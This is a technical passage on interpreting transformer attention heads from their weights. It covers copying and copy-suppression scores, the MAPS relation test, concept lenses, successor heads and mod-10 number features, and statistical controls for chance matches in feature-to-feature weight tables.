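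Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens lower their own scores. A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show this:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3\\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 2 and 1, so the ratio is 1, the highest possible. But the second column shows that attending to the second token lowers that token's own score by 1 and raises the other token's score by 3. This can happen because the two eigenvectors, $(3, -2)^\top$ and $(1, -1)^\top$, are nearly parallel. If they were perpendicular, positive eigenvalues would guarantee that every token raised its own score. In general, positive eigenvalues only guarantee that tokens raise their own scores on average, because a matrix's eigenvalues and diagonal entries have the same sum.

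The statistic is also of little use for anything other than copying. A head that did nothing but turn each day of the week into the next would have seven eigenvalues evenly spaced around a circle in the complex plane. They add up to zero, so the ratio would be zero even though the head is perfectly systematic.

Elhage and colleagues also suggested a simpler test, counting how often a token is among the $k$ tokens whose scores it raises most. Most later work uses some version of this count, which is easy to understand and works equally well when the expected output is a token other than the input.

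### Starting after the first MLP

A head in layer 10 of a real model doesn't read bare embeddings, because ten layers have already added to the stream. Researchers still want an input that depends on one token alone, and many of them now use the output of the first MLP layer. The matrix becomes

$$W_U W_O W_V\,\text{MLP}_0(W_E),$$

where the MLP acts on each token's embedding separately, with no contribution from the attention layer before it. Although the MLP is not linear, it only has to run once for each vocabulary token, so the test still needs no text.

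*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) explains why this helps in GPT-2 Small. The model uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, so the direct path $W_U W_E$ equals $W_E^\top W_E$, which is symmetric. On that path, "Barack" would be as likely to follow "Obama" as "Obama" is to follow "Barack". The model therefore needs another representation of its input tokens, which the first MLP seems to build. When the researchers deleted the original embedding from the stream just after this layer, average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so later layers apparently don't need that embedding.

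The same correction may not suit every model, and it is unclear exactly what it should include. The equation in *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* adds the MLP's output to the embedding, which worked better than the embedding alone. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) applied the first MLP in five of their six models but omitted it in Llama-3.1 70B because results were better without it. If researchers choose the input that makes heads look most interpretable, the scores will be somewhat too high, so a separate check against the running model is needed.

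### Name movers and copy suppression

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small finishes a sentence that mentions two people and then repeats one of the names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model predicts "Mary" over "John" more than 99 per cent of the time. One head at a time, they replaced the head's direct contribution with the one it makes on a sentence with other names, and found three heads that strongly favoured the right answer. These heads' attention to "Mary" averaged 59 per cent. The more they attended to a name, the more they wrote in the direction that raises its score.

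This suggested that the heads copy any name they attend to. To check, the researchers took the residual stream at the position of a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, and converted the result into token scores. The copy score is the proportion of 1,000 samples in which the name was among the top five tokens. All three heads scored above 95 per cent. An average head scored below 20 per cent, which shows that the test is hard to pass by accident.

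Two other heads worked against the right answer. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of these heads' OV matrices, the copy score was 98 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for an average head. So the heads lower the score of whatever name they attend to, which looks odd in a model trained to predict text.

McDougall and colleagues examined one of them, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict a second "love". The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes room for "war". They call this copy suppression. Using the matrix with the first MLP included, they found that 84.70 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary had themselves among the ten tokens whose scores they lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "their", which the model has little reason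 to copy naively.

The researchers then tested this interpretation on real text. In 78.24 per cent of the position pairs where the head's attention was above 10 per cent, the source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens. This figure is not strictly comparable with the one from the weights, which counts every vocabulary token once, because common tokens count more often in real text. Still, it is only slightly lower. The head's attention was harder to approximate. When the researchers reduced the head's input at important source positions to the first-MLP vector of the token there, its attention to those positions fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. A token vector that predicts the head's output may therefore be poor at predicting its attention.

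McDougall and colleagues tested this reading more directly with an intervention. They kept only the part of the head's output from each source position that lay along the source token's unembedding vector and lowered that token's score. They also limited the head to the source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced everything they removed with average values. They measured how much this changed the model's predictions, compared with replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average. The head preserved 76.9 per cent of the effect under both restrictions, and 81.1 per cent when only its output was restricted.

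These figures depend on the measure. The first drops from 76.9 to 45 per cent when judged by the absolute change in loss on each token. Similar restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, though less than for this one. Copy suppression is therefore a good description of most of what the head does, but a less exact one than the percentage implies.

Passing a copying test does not prove that a model relies on a head for copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) makes this point about heads that promote the repeated name in sentences like Wang and colleagues'. Such a head might carry the name from its source position, or it might just promote whichever name occurs twice. To distinguish these, the paper replaces the value vector at the name's first mention with that of a different name and leaves the rest unchanged. It bases its causal claim on interventions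 like this and treats the output score, 0.674 for one head, as descriptive.

### MAPS

Elhelo and Geva extended the top-$k$ test to any operation that one can write as a list of token pairs. For "country to capital", the list contains pairs such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). In their method, MAPS, the relation score of a head is the proportion of pairs it gets right:

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\big[\,t \in \text{top-}k(m_s)\,\big].$$

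Here $D_R$ is the list of pairs for relation $R$, and $m_s$ is the column of the token-to-token matrix for the source token $s$. The indicator is 1 if the target token $t$ has one of the $k$ highest scores in that column and 0 otherwise. The test for suppression uses $-m_s$ instead.

They scored every head in six models (GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B) on 20 relations. These included spelling ("word to first letter"), general knowledge, grammar ("verb to past tense") and translation. For most relations $k$ was 10, or 25 in the Llama models, whose vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens has more ways to write the same word. The test for copying was stricter, with $k$ at 1 or 3.

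A head counts as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15 per cent. This is a low bar, since the country list for Pythia has 32 pairs and a head needs only five correct capitals to pass. Elhelo and Geva tested the threshold by replacing the OV matrices with random ones that had the same mean and spread. In five models no random matrix passed for any relation, and in GPT-2 XL 5 out of 1,200 did, compared with 250 trained heads. The threshold therefore excludes matches that come only from similar embeddings. However, a control with the same low rank as a real head would have been more demanding, because these random matrices have full rank, whereas a real head's output is confined to a small subspace.

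The next question is whether a high score predicts what a head does on text. The researchers ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England", took each head's output at the last token and checked whether "London" was among its top tokens. They did this twice, first with the head forced to attend only to "England" and then with its normal attention. For each relation, they calculated the correlation across heads between this measured score and the score from the weights. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1 8B:

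| Relation | Highest score of any head | Correlation, attention forced | Correlation, normal attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Word to first letter | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Word to antonym | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Country to capital | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Word to last letter | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Product by company | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Work to location | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

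With forced attention, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 for 16 of the 19 relations tested in this model. In this condition the same OV matrix produces both scores, which differ mainly in whether its input is the first MLP's output or the full residual stream. A high correlation therefore shows that the first MLP's output is a good substitute for the full residual stream. Two of the three low values belong to relations that no head implements well, so there was little to predict. Elhelo and Geva also tested words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens, for 64 combinations of model and relation. In 53 of them, the correlation was within 0.05 of the single-token value or above it.

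Normal attention is the harder test because the head can look at other words. For "word to last letter", the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36. Elhelo and Geva suggest that some heads switch between operations depending on the context. The drops were sometimes larger in older models, such as from 0.88 to 0.45 for copying in Pythia 6.9B. The weights can correctly show an operation that a head performs only on some prompts. One head in GPT-2 Small scored 0.88 for name copying from its weights, but only 0.23 on "This is a document about" followed by a name. The score rose to 0.92 when the prompt listed names, each followed by an arrow and the same name again.

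In a second experiment, the researchers set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero and tested the model on questions that need the relation. Pythia 12B normally gave the right capital for 97 per cent of countries. It got none right without 75 of the capital heads, but still got 95 per cent right when 75 random heads were removed instead. Accuracy on control tasks hardly changed, so the damage was specific to the relation. But only 31 heads in this model pass the 15 per cent threshold for capitals, so more than half of the capital heads removed had scored below it.

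The effect was weaker in the Llama models. Removing the 54 heads that scored highest for translating English into Spanish raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B on that task from 94 to 97 per cent. Either other components do the translating, or the prompts didn't trigger the translation that these heads' weights allow. Even where accuracy falls sharply, the experiment shows only that the heads matter as a group, not that they matter because of the mapping in their OV matrices, since setting a head to zero also removes everything else it writes.

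MAPS can also work without a list of relations. Elhelo and Geva rank all tokens by the gain of their vectors through the OV matrix, take the top 30 and list the five tokens that each one promotes most. The language model GPT-4o then looks for a pattern in the list. One head in Pythia 6.9B turned "week" into "month" and "month" into "year". GPT-4o described a pattern for 60 to 96 per cent of heads in the middle and upper layers of two models, but for fewer in early layers, where heads may write things that token scores can't express. Human judges checked 272 heads and agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern for 80 per cent of them. In most of the other cases, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the judges could not see, so the percentages above are probably too high.

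### A lens made from eighty heads

Researchers can also reverse the test and use heads whose function they already know to find out what a hidden state contains. Induction heads, for example, help a model repeat earlier text. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. Token induction heads copy exact tokens, while concept induction heads copy the meanings of whole words and also contribute to translation. With the token heads disabled, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word.

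In a follow-up on Llama-2-7b, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up the OV matrices of the 80 top-ranked concept heads:

$$L = \sum_{h} W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}.$$

They call $L$ a concept lens. Multiplying a hidden state by $L$ gives roughly the sum of what these heads would write if they all attended to that position. The model never computes this sum, because the heads are in different layers, and the researchers justify using it mainly by the fact that it works. They built a token lens from 80 token heads in the same way.

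They tested the lenses on word analogies. If hidden states encode the relation between a country and its capital as a consistent direction, then the vector for "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" should be close to the vector for "Beijing". They ran each word through the model after a fixed phrase such as "She travelled to", multiplied its hidden state by the lens, did the arithmetic and checked whether the right answer was the word in the task nearest to the result. The concept lens was 80 per cent accurate, compared with 47 per cent for raw hidden states. A lens that summed the OV matrices of every head in the model did worse than the concept lens on these semantic analogies, so the choice of heads matters.

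The token lens did better on analogies about word forms, such as "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" giving "dancing", although it was less accurate than one might expect for such simple changes. Both lenses failed on many harder tasks. Some relations can't form a parallelogram. For example, if adding a vector turns "possible" into "impossible", adding it again can't turn "impossible" back into "possible".

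Each head's OV matrix has a low rank, but the sum of 80 of these matrices has full rank, so neither lens strictly confines a hidden state to a smaller subspace. Still, accuracy did not fall when Feucht, Wallace and Bau kept only the 256 strongest of each lens's 4,096 directions.

### What a whole token hides

The lenses show that one hidden state carries both a word's meaning and its spelling, and that different heads extract different parts of it. A test with whole tokens sends all of these parts through the OV matrix together. If the vector for "Monday" combines a part for "weekday", a part for "first in a sequence" and other details about the word, two heads can both pass the test by ranking "Tuesday" highest, but for different reasons. One might turn "first" into "second" and pass "weekday" along unchanged, while the other might respond only to a detail that is unique to "Monday".

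Testing more tokens narrows down what a head could be reading. A head that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and also "January" into "February" is unlikely to rely on a separate detail for each word, which is why the successor score covers several kinds of sequence. The score still doesn't identify the direction that the head reads. Token tests of copy suppression have a similar limit. In 42 per cent of the pairs that McDougall and colleagues examined, the source was among the ten most suppressed tokens but wasn't the most suppressed. In 90 per cent of those cases, the most suppressed token was a related form, such as " prison" when the source was " prisons". The researchers think the similar vectors of related tokens explain this only in part. The head may be reading a meaning that the two words share, which a token test can't isolate.

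A failed test is ambiguous too. If one part of a token's vector raises the expected score and another part lowers it, the two can cancel, and the head will appear to ignore the token. Elhage and colleagues also saw heads in slightly larger models that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose the right pronoun or verb form. These heads could fail any test that requires them to output the same token, even though they copy information about it.

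Heads in later layers read some features that no vocabulary token stands for, such as "the previous word was Monday" or "this text is inside square brackets", so whole-token tests cannot cover them. Elhelo and Geva say that MAPS is likely to miss idioms and positional features, among other things.

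## Number features in successor heads

Gould and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split the vectors of number tokens into features, then sent individual features through a successor head to find out which parts of a token's vector the head reads. Their main example, head 0 in layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B (L12H0), is the clearest case so far of a head transforming dictionary features in a way a person could predict, although the result depends partly on how the researchers chose the features.

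### The successor score

The first step was to find heads that increment. For this, Gould and colleagues used whole tokens from ordered sequences such as numbers, days, months and letters, and sent each token's vector through a head's OV matrix and the unembedding. If $D$ is the set of tokens, $C(s)$ the sequence that token $s$ belongs to, $s^+$ the next item and $m_s$ the list of token scores that the head produces for $s$, then

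$$\text{successor score} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[\,s^+ \text{ has the highest score in } m_s \text{ among the tokens in } C(s)\,\big].$$

A head that only copies scores zero, because given "Monday" it would rank "Monday" above "Tuesday". A head with random outputs would be right about one time in seven for days and one in twelve for months. The test compares the successor only with other members of its sequence, whereas MAPS compares it with the whole vocabulary. A head can therefore score well on this test even if it raises an unrelated word more than the successor.

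Using this measure, Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. A high score describes only the OV matrix, not where the head attends.

### Ten directions for the last digit

An SAE on the output of the first MLP layer could represent a number such as 35 with one feature for that exact number, a feature for numbers in the thirties, or separate features for the two digits. Gould and colleagues found that the features that most affected the successor's probability after passing through L12H0 corresponded to the number's last digit. Numbers ending in 5 shared one feature and numbers ending in 6 shared another.

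Averaging the features over 100 training runs gave ten directions, $f_0$ to $f_9$, called mod-10 features. (These are vectors, unlike the activation $f_k(x)$ in the SAE equations.) Averaging reduces the variation peculiar to a single run. If every run returned the same true direction plus independent noise, the noise in the average would be only a tenth as long. But no single dictionary has to contain any of the averaged directions exactly, so they look tidier than what a researcher would get from one SAE.

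If $f_5$ means "the last digit is 5" and the head adds one, then $W_U W_O W_V f_5$ should favour 6, 16, 26 and so on. As predicted, sending $f_i$ through the matrices raised the logits of tokens whose last digit is $i+1$, with 0 following 9.

$f_9$ alone is not enough to count, because ten of the numbers from 0 to 99 end in 0 and $f_9$ does not distinguish between them. For the input "29", some other part of the token's vector has to single out "30". Copying the tens digit would favour "20" instead.

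### Choosing features by their effect

The forward test would be more convincing if the selection of features had not involved the same matrix. Suppose that feature $k$, with decoder vector $d_k$, is active at strength $a_k$ when the model reads the number $s$. Through the head, it contributes

$$a_k\,\big(W_U W_O W_V\, d_k\big)_{s+1}$$

to the score of the next number. The feature has a large effect on that number's probability if this contribution is large compared with what the feature adds to other tokens. The forward test then computes $W_U W_O W_V d_k$ and checks whether the entry for $s+1$ is large, which for the numbers involved in the selection is nearly the same calculation.

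A selection like this can find a match even in noise. If 1,000 features had normally distributed random effects on the score of "36", the largest effect would on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Someone who picked and then tested that feature would conclude that it turns 35 into 36.

However, the same feature would rarely rank first for 5, 15, 25 and 35 by chance. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, any two numbers would share a top feature only once in a thousand cases. The SAE could easily have learned a separate feature for each number, and those features would have passed the selection just as well. The grouping by last digit is therefore the informative part of the result, since the shift from $i$ to $i+1$ follows largely from how Gould and colleagues chose the features.

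Even the grouping by last digit could come partly from the unembedding. If the unembedding vectors of "16", "26" and "36" share a component, a feature that raises the logit of one will tend to raise the others. A cleaner design would choose features by the numbers they activate on before passing them through the head. Without such a test, the best support is evidence that the vectors entering the head represent last digits.

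### Evidence that does not use the head

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. Gould and colleagues trained probes to recognise a number's last digit from the output of the first MLP layer, without using the head. The mean cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors and the mod-10 features was 0.71.

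The cosine of 0.71 between the probe's weight vector and $f_i$ is high compared with the median of 0.5 that Nanda measured between encoder and decoder vectors. The probe's weight vector acts like an encoder vector and $f_i$ like a decoder vector, so a cosine of 1 is too much to expect. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, but that baseline is too low here. Both methods learned from number tokens, whose vectors probably occupy a small part of the space, so even unrelated results would overlap somewhat.

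The probe also correctly classified 94 of 102 non-numeric tokens, compared with about ten expected from guessing. These tokens have a place in an order but contain no digits, so the probe can't have relied on how they are written. The first MLP seems to represent position in the same way for numbers and some other ordered words.

The third piece of evidence is that some MLP neurons fire with period 10 as the numbers increase. Neurons are part of the model, so this result doesn't depend on training a dictionary or a probe. But a period of 10 may only reflect the fact that some numbers are more common than others. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model it examined, and in older word embeddings. It even found them in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, though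 a count can hardly represent last digits.

Fu and colleagues also proved that a linear classifier can fail to recover the last digit even when the periodic signal is strong. In one of their constructions, a number with last digit $r$ and remaining digits $m$ has the one-dimensional embedding $Ar + Bm$. If $A = 1$ and $B = 0.001$, all numbers with the same last digit lie close together and are easy to classify. If $A = B = 1$, then 15 and 24 both have the embedding 6, and no classifier can distinguish them. The signal at period 10 is equally strong in both cases, because $B$ only spreads out numbers with the same last digit.

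Trained networks also had periodic patterns in their number embeddings from which a linear probe could not read the last digit. The researchers trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM's embeddings had the stronger signal at period 10, but a linear probe for the last digit did no better than chance on them. The probe scored 85 on the transformer's embeddings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In another experiment, the researchers trained a transformer on text in which they had replaced every number with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers. Its embeddings still had the periodic patterns, but probe accuracy fell to chance.

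These experiments were on embeddings, but the same reasoning applies to MLP neurons. The periodic neurons in Pythia add little to the case for last-digit features, which the probes test for directly. Work on other models supports the probes' result. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports that circular probes, which map each digit to a point on a circle, can read a number's digits one by one from the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Linear probes showed similar trends but were less effective.

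A probe shows only that the information is present, and L12H0 could still ignore it.

### Replacing one digit with another

Gould and colleagues used vector arithmetic to test whether the mod-10 features could control the head's output. They took the vector for a token such as "fifth", subtracted $f_5$, added $f_7$ and passed the result through the head. If the features mark position in a sequence, the output should favour "eighth".

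Write $W$ for $W_U W_O W_V$ and $x$ for the vector of "fifth". Then

$$W(x - f_5 + f_7) = Wx - Wf_5 + Wf_7.$$

The first term is the head's usual output, which favours "sixth". The second should reduce that preference, and the third should raise tokens that mean eight. The swap succeeds only if the last two terms outweigh everything in the first that favours a different answer, so their lengths matter as well as their directions. If $f_5$ is shorter than the part of "fifth" it is meant to remove, some of the old preference will remain.

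When the added digit was larger than the digit it replaced, the swap worked 89 per cent of the time for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent of the time for months. The result for months is in some ways more informative, because Gould and colleagues chose the features for their effect on numbers, which did not guarantee that subtracting $f_5$ and adding $f_7$ would make the head turn "May" into "August". Picking one of the twelve months at random would succeed about 8 per cent of the time. Months are also a poor fit for features of the last digit, since January and November share the last digit 1, and February and December share 2.

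The experiment changes the vector that enters the OV matrix, so it tests the matrix, not the model's predictions on real text. It goes beyond the probes by showing that changing these directions changes the head's output in the expected way.

Months may respond because the model represents them partly as numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied part of the hidden state from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying from a question about months into an addition prompt usually produced the sum, and never the name of a month.

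Directions fitted to plain addition were also used to steer answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. These directions came in pairs that trace waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. This is compatible with a description that uses one direction per digit, because waves with these three periods have values that depend only on a number's last digit.

The model did the addition in layer 18, mostly in 28 MLP neurons, and not in an attention head. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model then converts the sum into a month. Their study supports the idea that different sequences share number features, but it doesn't show that a successor head uses them.

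### What the ten features leave out

Given a whole number token, L12H0 promotes the next number and also tends to favour larger numbers over smaller ones. The mod-10 features don't show this greater-than bias when they pass through the same matrices.

The OV matrix is linear, and the last-digit part of a number's vector shows no such preference, so the bias must come from the rest of the vector. Some of the remaining directions could represent how large the number is, but they can't be identified from the ten features.

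The bias would also explain why the success rates for the swaps cover only replacements by a larger digit. If we subtract $f_7$ from "27" and add $f_3$, the expected answer is "24", but the rest of the vector still favours numbers above 27. Of the 90 ways to replace one digit with a different one, 45 lead to a larger digit, so the 89 per cent figure covers only half of the possible swaps.

Adding and subtracting the mod-10 features also failed to steer days and letters, which suggests that these features don't explain how the head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday". The head could have learned the days as seven separate pairs, since its 128-dimensional value vectors have plenty of room for them.

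Alternatively, the model might number the days differently from how the researchers did in their swaps. March is the third month, but Wednesday could be the third day or the fourth. For Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues used other experiments to decide which number belongs to which weekday. They could then steer weekdays, although they had to amplify the number signal to ten times its original strength. The failure in Pythia may therefore be specific to that model, that head or the steering method, and doesn't necessarily mean that language models represent days separately from numbers.

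L12H0 also completes acronyms, a task unrelated to adding one. A researcher who tested only number features would miss this, however well those features performed.

An account of a head can be incomplete even when the head transforms a feature exactly as predicted, and this account leaves out the head's best-known example. The forward test examines one direction at a time and doesn't measure how much of the head's output the tested directions explain. To measure that, one could subtract the features' contributions from the head's output on many tokens and see how much remained. One might also have to replace the ten separate directions with a different unit, since they may split up a single operation, "add one", that applies to all digits.

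### Successor heads in later work

Other studies support the existence of successor heads. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), working at the same time as Gould and colleagues, searched GPT-2 Small for the components it needs to continue sequences of numerals, number words and months. They independently identified head 9.1 (head 1 in layer 9) as a successor head, and found a similar one, 20.17, in Llama-2-7B. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a smaller model trained to imitate it, and reports a successor head in both.

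| Model | Head | Successor score (%) | Average head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 9.1 | 87.37 | 3.29 |
| DistilGPT2 | 4.1 | 96.64 | 4.89 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20.17 | 33.3 | 0.46 |

These scores are not comparable with those of Gould and colleagues. *Distilled Circuits* counts a success whenever the next item is among the head's top five tokens, even if the current item ranks higher. This can easily happen in GPT-2, where head 9.1 also put the current item in the top five in 59.27 per cent of examples. The figure was 3.61 per cent for the head in the smaller DistilGPT2, so that head separates succession from copying much more cleanly.

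Kissane and colleagues trained an SAE on the attention outputs of layer 9 in GPT-2 Small and found features that activate in sequences of numbers, dates or letters and raise the next item's score. The lengths of these features' decoder slices suggest that head 9.1 writes much of them. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), which breaks attention layers down into many sparse units, also recovers successor behaviour in Pythia-160M. These results show that successor heads are not an artefact of one scoring method, but neither study repeats the test with mod-10 features.

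It is less clear how much the head contributes to continuing a sequence. Lan and colleagues removed head 9.1 from the set of components they had found and measured how much higher the model scored the next item than the last one in its input. This difference fell by 35 per cent for numerals, 28 per cent for number words and 43 per cent for months. Removing the MLP in the same layer reduced it by more than 90 per cent.

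They also converted the residual stream into token scores after each layer and found that, on most prompts, the right answer became the top-scoring token only after that MLP. They conclude that the MLP is largely responsible for finding the next item, and that the head may only strengthen the answer or act as a backup. The head may instead write the next item too weakly to change the top token, and the MLP may amplify it. In that case, removing the MLP would do more damage than removing the head even though the increment began in the head, because in GPT-2 the MLP reads the head's output.

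Attention patterns are a poor substitute for the OV test. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) looked for successor heads in three models with about a billion active parameters by selecting heads that attend to the most recent item in a sequence. Xu scored attention to that item relative to most other positions. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate gave 91 per cent of its attention to the previous token and 7 per cent to the current one.

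Removing the top five candidates reduced accuracy much more in OLMo 1B than in OLMoE. In OLMo 1B, accuracy on sequences fell by about 81 percentage points, but all five heads were in the first layer, where removing five random heads lowered accuracy by 58 points on average. In OLMoE, which sends each token through only some of its MLP weights, accuracy fell by less than 2 points, whereas removing heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 58.

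Xu's results don't contradict those of Gould and colleagues, because Xu selected these heads by where they attend rather than by what their OV matrices do with "Monday". A head that increments could easily be missing from the top five, and a head that attends to the latest item could be copying it.

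## Tables of feature-to-feature weights, and how much of them is chance

Gould and colleagues began with a hypothesis about a head and tested a handful of directions. With a dictionary on each side of the head, one can compute the whole table of feature-to-feature weights and look for the largest entries. This requires no hypothesis or text, and it can reveal behavior that nobody thought to test for. But it also makes accidental matches much more likely, because the largest of several hundred million numbers will be big even if they all arise by chance.

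### Layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B

One public example is an informal post, which its author describes as the result of a short project. The author took two Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 features each, one for the residual stream after layer 12 and one for after layer 13, and computed the weights between their features through the heads of layer 13. The calculation included the learned weights of the normalisation layers before and after attention. To interpret the strongest pairs, the author used labels that GPT-4o had written for Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionary features.

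These are some of the 31 strongest pairs for head 0, with shortened labels:

| Input feature | Output feature | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The word "little" | Mathematical equations and physical variables | 0.633 |
| The word "little" | Prepositions | −0.629 |
| Mathematical notation | Types of hats and roofs | 0.379 |
| Constants in mathematical expressions | Mathematical or logical expressions | 0.363 |
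| Constants in mathematical expressions | Social equity | −0.353 |
| Scientific research | Verb forms for completed actions | 0.291 |

The author liked the last pair best, because scientific papers mostly report completed work. The negative weight on social equity also seemed to make sense. In a mathematical text, "equality" doesn't mean fairness, so the head might be suppressing the wrong meaning. But the author had no explanation for the strongest pair, in which "little" raises a feature for equations.

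The author proposed both explanations after seeing the results, and the full list suggests a less specific reading of the second. Three input features, two about mathematics and one about experimental methods, each raise the feature for mathematical expressions and lower the one for social equity. In all three cases, the positive weight is 1.02 to 1.03 times the size of the negative one. This would be expected if the two output features had nearly opposite encoder vectors within the dimensions that the head writes to. The head could then hardly raise one without lowering the other, so the two weights would count as one finding. Experimental methods have no obvious connection with equality, though a model might well place two meanings of "equality" opposite each other.

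The pattern is even stronger in head 7, where some of the top pairs made no sense to the author. The four that the author singled out form this block:

| Input feature | Healthcare job postings | Boys and masculinity |
|---|---|---|
| Object properties in programming | 0.715 | −0.703 |
| Numerical data and statistics | −0.702 | 0.694 |

The second row is almost exactly −0.98 times the first. Of the 31 pairs listed for this head, 28 fall into seven such blocks, so the list contains only about nine separate observations. SAE activations can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two features to represent positive and negative values along one direction, and pairs of opposite features would produce blocks like these. This is only a guess, because the post doesn't report the angles between the features. If it is right, the labels "programming objects" and "statistics" are probably wrong, since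 those topics aren't opposites.

The author acknowledges several other gaps. The output dictionary comes after the layer's MLP, which the calculation skips. Many labels were poor, and a feature labelled "product descriptions" kept appearing in unrelated text. The author also suspected that 16,384 features were too few to separate concepts cleanly. Some features recurred in the lists of several heads, perhaps because the normalisation weights amplify them. The post has no control to show how many sensible-looking pairs would appear for a head that does nothing systematic with these features.

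### How large a match to expect by chance

Two dictionaries of this size give $16{,}384^2$, or about 268 million, pairs per head. Suppose that the cosines between the head's outputs and the later encoder vectors were random. Gemma 2 2B has a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, where a random cosine has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. For $N$ values from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected maximum is at most

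$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N},$$

which is 0.13 here. A more exact estimate is 0.12, about six times a typical value. A cosine of 0.12 would be interesting for a pair that someone had named in advance, but the best pair in the table would reach it by luck.

This limit doesn't apply directly to the post's weights of 0.63 or 0.97, because they are unnormalised dot products. If $y_k$ is the head's output for input feature $k$, then

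$$e_m^\top y_k = \lVert e_m\rVert\,\lVert y_k\rVert \cos(e_m, y_k).$$

If the encoder vector had length 3 and the output had length 2, a chance cosine of 0.12 would give a weight of 0.72. We therefore need to know the lengths to tell whether a weight of 0.63 is unusual.

The limit also depends on where one measures the cosine. The post multiplied the input features by $W_V$ and the output features by $W_O^\top$, then took dot products between the resulting 256-dimensional vectors. These dot products equal those in the full stream, but the cosines differ because the vectors have different lengths. Random cosines in 256 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.06, and the largest of 268 million would be about 0.35.

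A simple correction for long encoder vectors is to divide each row of the table by its standard deviation. The strongest of 16,384 random inputs to an output feature would then be about 4 standard deviations above the mean. But one has to measure the baseline as well as calculate it, because real dictionaries contain clusters of similar features and their vectors may share a common component, so unrelated features can exceed the limits calculated for random vectors.

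### Controls for a table of weights

To find out how many large weights come from the dictionaries alone, one can replace the input features with random vectors that have the same mean and covariance as the real decoder vectors. Vectors spread evenly over all directions would be too weak a baseline. One can also apply a single random rotation to the whole input dictionary, which preserves the angles between features but removes any relation between the features and the head.

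One can also keep the features and change the head. If the social-equity feature ranks near the top for every head in the layer, the cause is probably a long encoder vector or a large normalisation weight. In Gemma 2 2B, each pair of heads shares a value matrix, so the comparison should include heads from other pairs. It is also useful to compare the head with a randomised version that keeps the singular values of its OV matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches each of its main directions, but randomises those directions. This preserves the OV matrix's low rank, which Elhelo and Geva's random matrices lacked.

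The gain provides a separate check, because an input feature with a high gain will have large weights with many output features, whatever they mean. "Little" takes the top two places in head 0's table, but this may be because it passes through the head unusually strongly. Dividing each column by the length of the head's output removes this advantage, although a feature with a very low gain can then look important when it isn't.

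None of these controls accounts for how loosely people may judge whether two labels match. More than half of the output labels in head 0's list mention mathematics, science, numbers or code, and so do many of the input labels, so some pairs will match by topic regardless of what the head does. One can measure this effect by shuffling the output labels, mixing the shuffled pairs with the real ones, and asking people to rate the pairs without knowing which are real.

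If raters find 30 per cent of shuffled pairs plausible, a list of 30 real pairs should contain about 9 plausible ones by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.5, so finding 12 would mean little. With 300 pairs, the same 40 per cent would give 120 plausible pairs against the 90 expected by chance, a difference of almost four standard deviations. The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, so the sample should include only one pair from each block of mirrored weights.

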